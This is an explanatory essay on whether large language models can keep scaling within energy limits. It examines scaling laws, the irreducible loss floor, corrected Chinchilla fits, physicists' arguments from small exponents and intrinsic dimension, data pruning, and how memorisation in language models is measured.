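# Whether language models can keep scaling within physical energy limits

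## What is being scaled, and what "unsustainable" could mean

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next small piece. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models. Since about 2020, the companies that build them have improved them largely by scaling, which means giving each new model more adjustable numbers, more text to learn from and more computation. This computation now uses large amounts of electricity. Live Science's *What's the biggest bottleneck to building better AI* reports that Microsoft has signed a long-term deal tied to the restart of a nuclear reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, to supply its data centres.

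Some physicists and critics of AI argue that developers cannot keep scaling language models. Others expect better chips, better algorithms or different designs to keep progress going without a matching rise in energy use. The dispute is hard for outsiders to follow, partly because of its vocabulary and partly because participants use "unsustainable" to mean different things.

### Training and running a model

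A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Its parameters, often called weights, are the numbers it uses to calculate a probability for every possible next token from the tokens so far. The largest models probably have trillions of parameters, though their makers rarely publish the figure.

The parameters start out random. During training, software feeds the model a stretch of real text, compares the model's probabilities with the token that came next, and shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that would have made that token more probable. Hansen and Succi (2026), in *A new kind of science*, write this step as a formula in which the new parameters equal the old ones minus the slope of the error times a small constant called the learning rate. The software repeats this step over an enormous body of text.

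Researchers call the error the loss. For each token, it is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct token, so a probability of one half gives a loss of 1 bit and a probability of one eighth gives 3 bits. The overall loss is the average over many tokens. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025) explain in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* that the difference in loss between two models is the number of extra bits per token the worse one would need to encode the same text. They cite a loss of 5.16 for GPT-2 and 4.36 for its successor, GPT-3. No model can reach zero loss, because text is partly unpredictable. For example, either "tea" or "coffee" could follow "she ordered a cup of". The part of the loss that no model could remove is the irreducible loss. Training can lower only the rest, which is the reducible loss.

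Computation is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, such as single additions or multiplications. Running a model takes about two FLOP per token for each parameter in use, roughly one multiplication and one addition. Training takes about three times as many, because working out the corrections to the parameters takes roughly twice as much arithmetic as making the prediction. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 2 trillion tokens of text would therefore take about 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

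*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that parameters and text have to grow together, because a small model cannot absorb a huge body of text and a huge model learns poorly from too little text. A model ten times larger, trained on ten times the text, therefore takes a hundred times the computation.

After training, a model's parameters usually stay fixed, and each answer it gives requires new computation, called inference. Large training runs happen occasionally, while inference goes on all day. Newer "reasoning" models add to it by writing long intermediate steps before they answer.

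### Energy and power

Chips use energy every time they switch a transistor or move a number between memory and processor. Nearly all of that energy becomes heat, and the cooling equipment that removes the heat also uses electricity.

Energy is measured in joules. Power is the rate of using energy, measured in watts, and one watt is one joule per second. A watt-hour is the energy a one-watt device uses in an hour, or 3,600 joules. *Bridging Brains and Machines* (2025) cites measurements by Jegham and colleagues of 0.43 watt-hours for a query to GPT-4.1 nano, a small model, and over 33 watt-hours for a long prompt to either of the reasoning models o3 and DeepSeek-R1. Developers have since replaced all three models, so the ratio of more than seventy is more informative than either figure.

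A data centre that draws one gigawatt for 100 days uses 2.4 terawatt-hours. Spreading the same computation over 200 days uses the same energy but halves the power the site needs. Longer runs therefore help a grid operator, who worries mainly about power, but do not reduce the fuel a country burns, which depends on energy. Developers have lengthened training runs by 26% to 50% a year, according to *Power demands of frontier AI training* by the research organisation Epoch AI, which expects this growth to slow to between 10% and 20% because companies do not want to wait so long for a result.

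Power and energy are easy to mix up. Succi (2024), in *Chatbots and zero sales resistence*, compares the brain's 20 watts with the largest models, which he describes as using at least ten million times more "energy", but his figures are in watts, so he is comparing power. A brain running at 20 watts for twenty years uses about 3.5 megawatt-hours of energy. Coveney and Highfield (2026), in *AI needs physics more than physics needs AI*, put the electricity behind current improvements at tens of gigawatt-hours, which is thousands to tens of thousands of times as much. The energy gap is smaller but still very large, though a trained model then serves millions of people rather than one.

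### What a power law is

Researchers who train models of many sizes find that the loss falls along a regular curve, which they call a scaling law. Its usual form, as *From Approximation to Emergence* gives it, is

L(C) = L∞ + A · C^(−α)

Here C is the amount of computation (or the number of parameters, or the amount of text), L∞ is the irreducible loss, A is a constant and α is the scaling exponent. The second term, the reducible loss, follows a power law, so multiplying C by a given factor reduces the term by the same proportion whatever the starting value of C.

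Suppose, with invented numbers, that the irreducible loss is 1.6, that the first model takes one unit of computation, and that each halving of the reducible loss takes ten times as much computation as the one before.

| Computation | Reducible loss | Total loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 2.4 |
| 10 | 0.4 | 2.0 |
| 100 | 0.2 | 1.8 |
| 1,000 | 0.1 | 1.7 |
| 10,000 | 0.05 | 1.65 |

The curve keeps falling, but with diminishing returns. Moving from the first row to the second lowers the loss by 0.4 for nine extra units, while the next step lowers it by 0.2 for ninety, a twentieth as much per unit. The exponent α in this example is about 0.3. In general, halving the reducible loss multiplies the number of units needed by 2^(1/α), which is very sensitive to α. The factor is 4 if α is 0.5 and 1,024 if it is 0.1.

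Researchers dispute which exponent real models follow. *Neural Scaling Universality* (2026), for instance, reports exponents of 0.14 to 0.19 early in training and about one third later. No theorem guarantees that a curve fitted over one range will hold over the next.

A more efficient chip reduces the energy needed for every row in the table by the same proportion, so the factor of ten between rows remains. But if operations per joule rose tenfold every five years, a developer could halve the reducible loss every five years on a constant supply of energy. Growth in the computation required is a problem only when it outpaces growth in efficiency.

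### Three meanings of "unsustainable"

In its strictest sense the word would mean that physical law forbids further scaling, much as it forbids a perpetual motion machine. There is a relevant law. Erasing one bit of information releases a minimum amount of heat, the Landauer limit, and at room temperature that is about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules. But a scaling law is an observation about how models learn, and it carries no information about how close chips are to that floor. *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026) derives the shrinking gain per joule from the power law and then adds that the result "does not imply proximity to thermodynamic limits". (The phrase "thermodynamic limit" does appear in the physicists' writing on language models. There it means the behaviour of a system as its size goes to infinity, and has nothing to do with heat.)

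In a more practical sense, scaling could be unsustainable if developers want more electricity than anyone can generate and deliver in time. Sampsa Samila of IESE Business School told Live Science that the shortage is of reliable capacity at the right place and time, not of energy itself. Works in Progress' *Why American data centers can’t plug in* (2026) similarly argues that the United States has the electricity but struggles to get it to data centres. Such a shortage can delay a project for years, but money, permits and construction can eventually fix it, at least up to a point.

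Even if scaling is physically possible and the power stations get built, the improvement could still be too small to justify the expense. In a 2024 essay, Succi asks whether chatbots deserve a substantial share of the world's energy budget. Hansen and Succi repeat the question and call it "social and ethical". They point out that top supercomputers also draw around ten megawatts, but they think those machines give a return for it.

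Authors switch between these senses, sometimes within a page. About halfway through his essay, Succi declares that the planet "just cannot sustain" the energy required, which sounds like a claim about physics or supply, although the preceding argument is about worth. Succi, Coveney and Hansen (2026), in *On the Smallness of the Large Language Models Scaling Exponents*, describe "an unsustainable regime in terms of energy resources". They calculate how many times more resources it takes to halve the loss. To tell whether that increase would cause a shortage, one also needs to know how much energy the starting point used, how fast efficiency is rising and how much electricity is available. Without those figures, the calculation bears on worth, and only loosely on supply.

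### Forever, or for another ten or twenty years

Nobody seriously disputes that scaling must eventually stop, since exponential growth in any physical quantity does. Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030* estimates that training computation has been growing about fourfold a year, which would multiply it by about a million in ten years. Efficiency gains have absorbed part of the growth, but the power needed to train a leading model has still more than doubled every year for a decade, according to a report by Epoch AI and the Electric Power Research Institute, summarised in Modern Power Systems' *Huge growth in power needed for AI model training*. If a leading training run drew one gigawatt today, roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor, then at that rate a leading run would need a thousand reactors in ten years and a million in twenty.

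The open question is therefore about the near term. Epoch AI asked in 2024 whether the fourfold annual growth could last until 2030, and *Can AI scaling continue through 2030* concludes that training runs of about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP are likely possible by then, a jump comparable to the one from GPT-2 to GPT-4. It expects power to be the first constraint, ahead of chip manufacturing, and says that going further would take vastly more energy infrastructure. In *The wall confronting large language models*, the physicists Coveney and Succi (2025) accept that the loss is still falling and that no wall has appeared, but call the exponents "too small to be sustainable beyond the present".

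### The argument in five premises

Put together from its various authors, the case against scaling runs as follows.

1. Better models need multiplicatively more computation: each further improvement of the same kind multiplies the cost.
2. What the extra computation buys is mostly memorisation, that is, stored information about particular training examples, with little gain in grasping general patterns.
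3. Computation has an energy cost that cannot fall without limit.
4. The supply of energy is bounded.
5. Efficiency gains and new designs will not close the gap between the energy that scaling needs and the energy available.

If these premises hold, improvement by scaling has to stop. Premises 3 and 4 guarantee a limit, though it could be very distant. Premises 1 and 5 imply that it is close. Premise 2 concerns whether the result is worth having, so someone could reject it and still think that the electricity will run short.

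None of the main critics sets out all five premises. Peter Coveney of University College London, Sauro Succi of the Italian Institute of Technology and Alex Hansen of the Norwegian University of Science and Technology rely mainly on premise 1. Coveney also supports premise 2. He and Succi suspect that testing a model on held-out text from the same dataset measures memorisation more than learning, and he and Roger Highfield of the Science Museum in London compare machine learning to a "glorified 'look up' table". That comparison is hard to reconcile with Succi, Coveney and Hansen's praise for language models for compressing information to a remarkable degree.

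The physicists support only part of premise 5. Coveney and Highfield recommend combining machine learning with physical theory, and they see promise in analogue and quantum computing. Succi and colleagues favour "world models" that respect physics. They all reject more of the same design, but the full premise also rules out new designs, which is a stronger claim than any they defend.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and emeritus professor at New York University, argues in *The most underreported and important story in AI right now* (2025) that adding data and chips no longer brings the returns it once did, and that scaling laws are "mere observations that might not hold forever". When he writes that "none of this looks to be sustainable", he is talking about whether investors will get their money back. He mentions energy only in passing, as part of the cost of xAI's Grok 3, and the models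 he used as evidence in February 2025 are long out of date.

The other camp agrees that better models take more computation. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* calls compute scaling "the key to AI progress". Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, writes that capabilities keep growing predictably with the computation and energy that go into training, and expects the American AI sector to need at least 50 gigawatts of capacity by 2028. Anthropic has an obvious interest in getting that capacity built. Still, its position shows that the critics and the builders share much of premise 1. Both expect energy demand to grow, but they disagree about whether to meet it.

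Other writers doubt premise 5. The energy analyst Amory Lovins (2025) thinks the demand may never materialise. He calls AI's future electricity needs "wildly uncertain", partly because technical efficiency roughly quadruples each year, and recalls that in 1999 the American coal industry predicted that information technology would use half the nation's electricity by 2020. Gundlach and colleagues accept the diminishing returns, but expect developers on small fixed budgets to end up close behind the leaders, because each extra unit of computation helps the leaders less while better chips and algorithms help everyone.

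## The argument from small scaling exponents

Critics and builders agree that each further improvement multiplies the resources needed, so the dispute over premise 1 is about how large the multiplier is. Coveney and Succi estimate that cutting the loss tenfold takes ten billion times the resources, or 10^20 times if one counts computation alone. They call the remaining scope for improvement "absolutely untenable".

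### The calculation

Their exponents come from Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, a study that OpenAI researchers led. The team trained models with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters on between 22 million and 23 billion tokens of web text. When they varied one of parameters, text or computation and kept the others ample, the loss fell along a nearly straight line on logarithmic axes. Coveney and Succi write the result as

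L = (N/N_c)^(−α)

N stands for any of the three quantities, and N_c is the value of N at which the formula gives a loss of 1. The formula has no irreducible loss term. They quote exponents of 0.075 for parameters (the original has 0.076), 0.095 for text and 0.05 for computation, and round up to 0.1 to be generous.

Dividing the loss by k requires multiplying N by k^(1/α). If α is 0.1, halving the loss requires multiplying N by 1,024, a figure Succi and colleagues stress in their 2026 follow-up, and a tenfold cut requires multiplying it by 10¹⁰. For power consumption, Coveney and Succi use the computation exponent, 0.05. Halving the loss then takes 2²⁰, or about a million, times the computation, and a tenfold cut takes 10²⁰ times. They also apply the exponent of 0.1 to information, so if the data doubled every year, the information in it would double only every ten years.

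The arithmetic is correct, but the same law seems less severe over small increases in scale. Kaplan and colleagues calculate that doubling the parameters lowers the loss by about 5%, and the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) also gives a reduction of a few percent per doubling.

### The comparison with numerical methods

Coveney and Succi come from computer simulation, where people judge a method by how fast its error shrinks as they add computing power. A grid method solves an equation by calculating values at evenly spaced points. In one dimension, a typical grid method has an exponent of 2, so doubling the number of points cuts the error to a quarter. In d dimensions, the same number of points must be spread across every dimension, so the exponent drops to 2/d.

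Monte Carlo methods sample points at random instead, and their exponent is 1/2 in any number of dimensions. Above four dimensions, they converge faster than the typical grid method. Reducing the error tenfold still takes a hundred times as many samples, which simulation scientists already find hard to tolerate.

Language models scale better than grid methods but worse than Monte Carlo. Coveney and Succi treat a text of 100 ten-letter words as a point in a space of 1,000 dimensions. To reach an exponent of 0.1 there, a grid method would need an exponent of 100 in one dimension, which they call "completely unimaginable". The paper's main graph compares language models with Monte Carlo. For the same reduction in error, Monte Carlo must grow in size by a factor of 100 and a language model by a factor of 10¹⁰.

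That second comparison is unfair. A Monte Carlo run usually estimates an average, such as the pressure of a liquid, as Coveney and Succi note in parentheses. A language model has to learn a different set of probabilities for every context it might be given. Learning a function in many dimensions is much harder than estimating one number, so an exponent of 1/2 is not a natural standard for it.

They add a larger caveat, calling the loss a "pseudo-metric" and warning that a falling loss does not necessarily mean success. Zero error in a simulation means a perfect answer, but pushing a language model's loss too low on its training text can make the results worse, and a slightly wrong guess at the next word often does no harm. Equally, a slowly falling loss need not mean slow progress. The next section examines how well loss tracks ability.

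They use "wall" to mean a point beyond which more resources increase the error, which would be worse than a small exponent. Their example is a numerical derivative. Shrinking the step size improves the answer until the step reaches about 10⁻³ in single precision or 10⁻⁶ in double, below which rounding errors dominate and the answer gets worse. Their case against language models does not depend on the error rising in this way.

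### Why the exponents might be small

Coveney and Succi suggest two causes, and the suggestions mix proof with conjecture.

The first begins with a network's layers, each of which multiplies its inputs by weights and passes the results through a nonlinear function. If the inputs follow a bell curve (a Gaussian distribution), the outputs generally will not. This follows from the standard rule for changing variables in a probability distribution, and Coveney and Succi illustrate it with 10,000 random numbers. With a weight of 0.1, the numbers keep their bell shape after passing through the nonlinear function, but with a weight of 2 they pile up in two humps.

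The rest of the argument is conjecture. They propose that language models produce fat-tailed distributions, in which extreme values are far more common than in a bell curve, and that the resulting errors shrink very slowly as data accumulates. They give no measurement of such tails in a language model. They acknowledge that a distribution can be non-Gaussian without having fat tails, and that the nonlinear functions in practical models seem to guard against them.

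Their worked example does not produce a small exponent either. They take a very fat-tailed distribution, cut it off at a hundred times its typical width, and find that it requires 10,000 times as many samples as a bell curve for the same accuracy. But the error still falls as the inverse square root of the number of samples, so the fat tails raise the constant in front of the power law and leave the exponent at 1/2. A distribution with infinite variance could lower the exponent, but they set that case aside because real data are finite.

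The other proposed cause is spurious correlation. Cristian Calude and Giuseppe Longo proved that very few of the possible strings of a given length are regular enough to compress. For strings of 1,024 bits, Coveney and Succi put the share at about one in 10³⁹, which they interpret as the ratio of true to spurious patterns in a dataset. But the theorem counts every possible string, and almost all of those are noise, while written text is one of the rare compressible kinds. Spurious patterns also would not help a model predict text it has not seen, yet the loss on such text keeps falling as models grow. Neither proposed cause comes with a calculation that yields exponents of 0.05 or 0.1, so for now both are only candidate explanations.

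### The part of the loss that no model can remove

Kaplan and colleagues wrote that their trends "must eventually level off". A power law without a floor implies that a large enough model would predict text perfectly, which they did not believe.

They also noticed that, with enough computation, their computation law would predict a lower loss than was possible under their text law. They estimated that this contradiction would arise at roughly 9 × 10²³ FLOP and a loss of about 1.7 nats per token (a nat is 1.44 bits), but warned that the scale could be off by a factor of ten either way. They expected the laws to fail at or before that point, and guessed that 1.7 nats per token might be close to the true unpredictability of text. The training runs that Epoch AI considers likely to be possible by 2030 would use about 200,000 times as much computation.

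Coveney and Succi's graph begins at 10¹⁴ parameters with a loss of 1 and ends at 10²⁴ parameters with a loss of 0.1. If the lowest achievable loss is near 1.7, no model of any size could reach any of the losses on that line. In that case the tenfold reduction is impossible, and the energy it would require is irrelevant.

Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind put the floor into the formula. For *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) they trained more than 400 models, with up to 16 billion parameters and 500 billion tokens, and fitted

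L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here N is the number of parameters, D the number of training tokens and E the irreducible loss. The fitted values are about 1.69 for E, 0.34 for α and 0.28 for β. Researchers call the formula the Chinchilla law, after the 70-billion-parameter model trained to test it. With E subtracted from the loss, the exponents are three to four and a half times as large as Kaplan's.

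The two teams also disagreed about how to use more training compute. Kaplan and colleagues recommended using most of it to add parameters, while the Chinchilla team recommended increasing parameters and text at the same rate. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) links the disagreement partly to how Kaplan's team counted parameters, and finds that the Chinchilla recommendation holds under various changes to the analysis.

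The physicists chose to answer the version of the objection from Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*. A model represents each word or concept as a direction in a space of at most a few thousand dimensions. It has many more concepts than dimensions, so the directions overlap, which causes errors. The field calls this overlap superposition. Liu and colleagues show that, in a small artificial model, these errors shrink in inverse proportion to the model's width, or number of dimensions.

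They then examined four families of open models, from about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. The loss fell steadily with width but did not extrapolate to zero at infinite width, so they fitted a power law plus a constant. They found an exponent of 0.91 ± 0.04 for width, which corresponds to roughly 0.36 for parameters. If their account is right, they say, this kind of scaling is "reaching its limits", because widening a model is an inefficient way to improve it.

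### The running exponent

In reply, Succi and colleagues first defend the comparison with numerical methods. They argue that the error of any sound method should vanish as resources grow, and that a field that drops this requirement gives up a basic scientific standard. But the Chinchilla law meets the requirement. Even a model that had learned the true probabilities of text perfectly would have a loss of E, because the text itself is unpredictable by that amount. A simulation's error therefore corresponds to the reducible loss, which is the loss above E, and in the formula this goes to zero.

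They then waive the requirement and argue that the floor, which they call the pedestal, changes nothing. They define a running exponent, the slope of the total loss on logarithmic axes at a given size. For a power law with a floor it works out as

running exponent = α × (reducible loss ÷ total loss)

With α at one third and floors between 1% and 20% of the starting loss, they show the running exponent dropping quickly into the range of 0.05 to 0.1. They conclude that the larger Chinchilla exponent has no bearing on models of today's size and that the small ones still govern. (They label the small exponents "Anthropic", although the 2020 paper came from OpenAI.)

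The formula is right, but the running exponent is unsuitable for their purpose. As a model approaches the floor, the reducible share of its loss goes to zero, and so does the running exponent, however large α is. In one of their cases, the floor is 1% of the starting loss. After the model grows a millionfold, the running exponent has halved from one third to one sixth, although 99% of the reducible loss is gone.

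Two learners can have the same running exponent of 0.05 but differ greatly in efficiency. Suppose the first has α = 0.05 and no irreducible loss, while the second has α = 0.5, the Monte Carlo rate, but only a tenth of its remaining loss is reducible. To halve its reducible loss, the first needs about a million times the resources and the second needs four times. A small running exponent therefore cannot show that a method is inefficient.

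The same formula may explain Kaplan's small exponents. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) re-estimated the Chinchilla law in *Chinchilla Scaling*, as described below. On their figures, with unlimited text, the running exponent for parameters is about 0.11 at 100 million parameters and 0.06 at one billion. Kaplan's largest models were in that size range, and his exponent of 0.076 lies between the two values. The match is only rough because the datasets and counting rules differ, but a curve with a floor and an exponent of about one third would have looked much like what he saw.

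Succi and colleagues are right that the floor does not make the total loss fall faster. At Chinchilla's size, the re-estimated law gives a running exponent for computation of only 0.014, well below the 0.05 that they find alarming, so the total loss should fall very little from now on. But most of that loss is the floor rather than a shortcoming of the model, and Kaplan and colleagues had already suggested in 2020 that the distance from the floor would be the more meaningful measure.

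### What halving the reducible loss costs

The useful question is how much computation it takes to halve the part of the loss that training can still remove. Training takes about 6 × N × D FLOP. For a given budget, the best split between parameters and text makes both removable terms of the Chinchilla law shrink at the same rate, as the budget to the power −γ, where

γ = αβ/(α + β)

The unrounded Chinchilla exponents, 0.3392 and 0.2849, give γ = 0.155, so a halving takes 2^(1/0.155), or about 88 times the computation.

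Besiroglu and colleagues, at Epoch AI, found that this fit was faulty. They had no access to the original data, so they recovered 240 of the training runs from a published graph, reading each loss from the colour of its dot. The published formula fitted these points badly. One reason was that an exponent had been rounded from 0.2849 to 0.28, which inflates the text term by about 13% at a typical dataset size. The other was that the original team's fitting software had stopped too early, which the team later confirmed. The stated error margins were so narrow that justifying them would have required about 600,000 training runs.

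The corrected exponents are 0.348 for parameters and 0.366 for text, with a loss floor of 1.82. These give γ = 0.178, which means that halving the loss above the floor takes about 49 times the computation. If the errors in the two exponents are independent, their margins put that multiple somewhere between 40 and 60.

Both fits describe models from 2022 or earlier. In *Neural Scaling Universality*, the most directly relevant newer work, Yizhou Liu and Jeff Gore of MIT argue that the loss above the floor falls as the cube root of training text and the cube root of parameters, and therefore as the sixth root of computation. Halving that loss then takes 2⁶, or 64, times as much computation. They tested this on the recovered Chinchilla data and on Farseer, a separately designed family of models, and it fit both well. They fixed the exponents in advance and adjusted only the constants, so the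 tests show that one sixth is compatible with the data, but nearby values might fit too.

| Fit | What shrinks | Exponent for computation | Computation to halve it | Computation for a tenfold cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 law, rounded up by the critics | Total loss | 0.1 | 1,024 times | 10¹⁰ times |
| 2020 law, as published | Total loss | 0.05 | 1 million times | 10²⁰ times |
| Chinchilla law, 2022 | Reducible loss | 0.155 | 88 times | 3 million times |
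| Chinchilla law, corrected 2024 | Reducible loss | 0.178 | 49 times | 400,000 times |
| Cube-root law, 2026 | Reducible loss | 0.167 | 64 times | 1 million times |

Other recent studies use the same form. *Scaling Collapse Reveals Universal Dynamics in Compute-Optimally Trained Neural Networks* (2025) routinely subtracts an estimated floor before comparing training runs. *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) covers diffusion models, which produce text by refining many positions at once instead of writing from left to right. Their parameters and training text should also grow at the same pace, but their fitted floor is higher. Since the unpredictability of text does not depend on the model predicting it, a fitted floor must partly reflect the kind of model and how its loss is measured. A better design might therefore reduce some of the loss that these formulas treat as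 irreducible.

Epoch AI estimates that training computation grows fourfold each year. At that rate, reaching 49 to 88 times the computation takes about three years, while halving the total loss under the exponent of 0.05 would take ten. Premise 1 therefore holds in a weaker form. The multiplier is steep, and three halvings in a row would take more than 100,000 times the computation, but the multiplier for one halving is thousands of times smaller than the 2020 exponent for computation suggests. How much extra electricity the added computation requires depends on efficiency gains, which a later section covers.

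The critics can fairly point out that halving the reducible loss barely changes the total. On the corrected fit, a model of Chinchilla's size has a loss of 1.97, of which only 0.16 is reducible. Multiplying the computation by 49 would halve that part and lower the total to 1.90, a fall of 4%. Whether 4% is trivial depends on what the model has to learn to achieve it. All of these estimates also extrapolate a long way, since the Chinchilla runs stopped at 16 billion parameters, far fewer than today's largest models have. *From Approximation to Emergence* therefore treats such a law as a "local empirical model".

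### Intrinsic dimension and the number 40

Succi and colleagues' second argument does not depend on Kaplan's measurements. It uses a formula from Utkarsh Sharma and Jared Kaplan's *A Neural Scaling Law from the Dimension of the Data Manifold* (2020) that relates the scaling exponent to the data's intrinsic dimension, the number of independent coordinates needed to locate a data point. For example, locating a point on a mountain road takes only one coordinate, the distance along the road, even though the road winds through three-dimensional space. *A Comparative Study of Learning Paradigms in Large Language Models* (2024) explains that Sharma and Kaplan measured intrinsic dimension inside trained networks, particularly in the final hidden layer.

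The formula follows from a short argument. Divide a cube of d dimensions, with sides of length 1, into N small cells with sides of length s, so that N = s^(−d). Now approximate a smooth function by a constant in each cell. Within a cell the function can drift from the constant by an amount proportional to s, so the squared error is proportional to s², which equals N^(−2/d). A sloping straight piece in each cell does better: the error is proportional to s² and its square to s⁴, or N^(−4/d). If N counts parameters, then

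α ≈ 4/d

Succi and colleagues estimate that the intrinsic dimension, d, for current chatbots is about 100, in a space of several thousand dimensions. They write that any dataset with d above 40 has a scaling exponent below 0.1 and is "doomed to unsustainability".

This conclusion does not follow, because the argument introduces 4/d as a lower bound on the exponent. If the bound is below 0.1, the true exponent could still be larger. The conclusion would follow if 4/d were an upper bound or an accurate estimate, but the numbers do not support the latter. A dimension of 100 gives a predicted exponent of 0.04 for parameters, about half of even Kaplan's 0.076.

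The comparison is even worse with a floor. The derivation measures the distance between the approximation and the true function, which vanishes as N grows. Its counterpart in a language model is the reducible loss, whose measured exponent for parameters is about 0.35. The formula then gives a dimension of 11 or 12, far below 40. Either the relevant dimension is much smaller than 100 or the formula does not describe language models. Neither paper explains why scaling should stop being sustainable at an exponent of 0.1.

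The MIT group offers a reason to doubt the formula. They propose that the exponents come from the mathematics of the models: overlapping directions, averaging across layers and the function that turns a model's scores into probabilities. The structure of the data, they suggest, mostly affects the constants. If they are right, a dataset of high intrinsic dimension would take more resources to learn from but would not have a smaller exponent. They present this as a hypothesis that needs more testing, and Liu and colleagues call their theoretical analysis "shallow".

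Succi and colleagues add that the exponent is even smaller if the data are rough. The derivation assumes a smooth function, one that looks straight when magnified enough. The speed of a turbulent fluid isn't smooth, because it keeps fluctuating at ever smaller distances. In Andrey Kolmogorov's 1941 theory, the difference in speed between two nearby points grows as the cube root of the distance between them. This gives a roughness exponent h of 1/3, compared with h = 1 for a smooth signal. Succi and colleagues propose α ≈ 4h/d for such data. With h at 1/3, data of dimension 40 would scale like smooth data of dimension 120, the exponent would drop to 0.033, and a halving would take about a billion times the resources.

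They may even be too optimistic. Sloping pieces have no advantage over flat ones when the function is this rough, so their reasoning leads to an exponent of 2h/d, half the one they give. This matters only if the probabilities in language are rough in this sense, which they do not measure. They say they are drawing an analogy between language models and turbulence and claim no direct connection.

### Whether better data can change the exponent

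If developers could raise the exponent from one sixth to one third, halving the error would take 8 times as much computation instead of 64.

Careful selection of training data might do this. Large collections of examples are repetitive, and a randomly chosen new example adds less as the collection grows. In *Beyond neural scaling laws* (2022), Ben Sorscher and colleagues studied the effect of keeping only the informative examples. According to *Neural networks* (2023), an overview of the theory, they calculated that the error of a perceptron, a very simple network, can fall almost exponentially with the amount of data if there is a good way to tell which examples are worth keeping. They also got error to fall faster than a power law in experiments with image-recognition networks.

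A good way to choose which examples to keep is hard to find. *Data pruning and neural scaling laws* (2023) examines methods that score each example, for instance by how strongly it affects training, and keep those with the best scores. Most of these methods do worse than random selection when they keep 30% of the data or less, the range where pruning was supposed to improve on the power law. This happens because the examples they keep no longer resemble the data that the model will face.

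The evidence for language models is mixed. The MIT hypothesis implies that better data lowers the constants and leaves the exponents unchanged. *Coupled Scaling* (2026), by the legal scholar Wang, proposes a theory of when two learning systems should share an exponent, and motivates it with earlier results that point both ways. One study found that the exponent for data stayed the same under several interventions. Another compared two designs with nearly the same size and computation per token, and found that the loss fell more steeply in the one that ran its middle layers twice. The designs also differed in other ways, so the cause is uncertain. None of these results shows that data selection has raised the exponent of a large language model.

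However, a small reduction in the constant can save a lot of computation. If the exponent is one sixth, a method that cuts the reducible loss by 10% at every scale lets a developer reach the same result with 0.9⁶, or 53%, of the computation. If the exponent is 0.05, the developer needs only 12%. The smaller the exponent, the more computation it takes to lower the loss, and so the more energy a developer saves by lowering it another way.

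## Whether progress comes from memorising more text

If premise 2 is right, developers are using enormous amounts of electricity to make an increasingly complete copy of the internet. Succi and colleagues distinguish "true learning", which they equate with handling unseen data, from "mere memorization". The distinction is reasonable, but researchers use the word memorisation for several things and measure them in different ways.

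### Recall, facts and traces of a dataset

Verbatim recall is the easiest kind of memorisation to measure. Biderman, Prashanth and colleagues (2023), in *Emergent and Predictable Memorization in Large Language Models*, count a passage as memorised if a model, given 32 tokens from its training text, reproduces the next 32 exactly. They tested Pythia, a family of open models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters, all trained on the same text in the same order. The largest model had memorised 95.6% of the passages that the smallest had, but these made up only 19.7% of its own total. It had therefore memorised about five times as many passages as the smallest, with about 170 times as many parameters.

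Exact reproduction does not always show memorisation, though. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) point out in *How much do language models memorize?* that a model can add two numbers correctly without ever having seen that sum. A model can also write "cat" a thousand times on request without having memorised that text.

A model must still store facts that no general rule yields, such as a person's date of birth. *Physics of Language Models* (Allen-Zhu and Li, 2025) defines a fact as a name, an attribute and a value, such as "USA, capital, Washington D.C." A model that has stored a fact can do more than recall the passage it came from, because it can use the fact in sentences it has never seen. After training on an invented biography of Anya Forger, for example, it can answer a question about her birthday and, with some further training, compare her birthday with someone else's.

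The broadest definition covers any information that a model holds about its particular training data. Morris and colleagues measure it by how many bits the model saves in encoding a text. Part of the saving comes from general patterns such as grammar or arithmetic. To remove that part, they compare the model with a reference model that stands in for the general patterns:

unintended memorisation = H(x | θ) − H(x | θ, θ̂)

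Here x is the text, θ the reference model and θ̂ the model under test. H is the number of bits needed to encode x using the models after the bar. In practice, the second term uses whichever of the two models gives the text the higher probability. If x states the value of 2¹⁰⁰, a number too long to guess, a reference model that can multiply already predicts it, so the formula counts no memorisation.

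Coveney and Succi mean something different when they liken success on held-out text to memorisation, and their example is the protein-structure program AlphaFold. It tends to predict well for proteins that resemble those in its training data, and it fails substantially more often on structures from other sources. That is a weakness, but a program that predicts a new protein's structure from similar ones has still generalised, though only to cases close to its training data.

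### How much a model can hold

To measure storage separately from generalisation, Morris and colleagues trained small GPT-2-style models, with 100,000 to 20 million parameters, on sequences of 64 tokens drawn at random from a vocabulary of 2,048. Each token carries 11 bits, so each sequence carries 704. Because the tokens are independent, a model has no patterns to generalise from and can lower its loss only by storing them.

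As the researchers added sequences, the stored information rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. Doubling the precision of each parameter from 16 to 32 bits raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83, so most of the added bits stored no data. These figures are lower bounds, because ordinary training may not find the most efficient way to store data. The version for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, retitled *How much can language models memorize?*, keeps the estimate of 3.6.

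The team then trained models on web text after carefully removing duplicates. Models trained on little text memorised all of it. Unintended memorisation rose with the amount of text until the dataset contained more information than the model could hold, at roughly 100,000 sequences, and then fell. At about that point, the loss on unseen text began to improve. One explanation is that a full model can lower its loss further only by finding patterns that many passages share.

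Part of the fall comes from the choice of reference, a model that may be much larger. The formula counts only what the small model predicts better than the reference, which is little on a large dataset. But a separate test supports the main finding. On the largest datasets, the models completed training passages word for word about as often as passages they had never seen, so the remaining recall came from generalisation.

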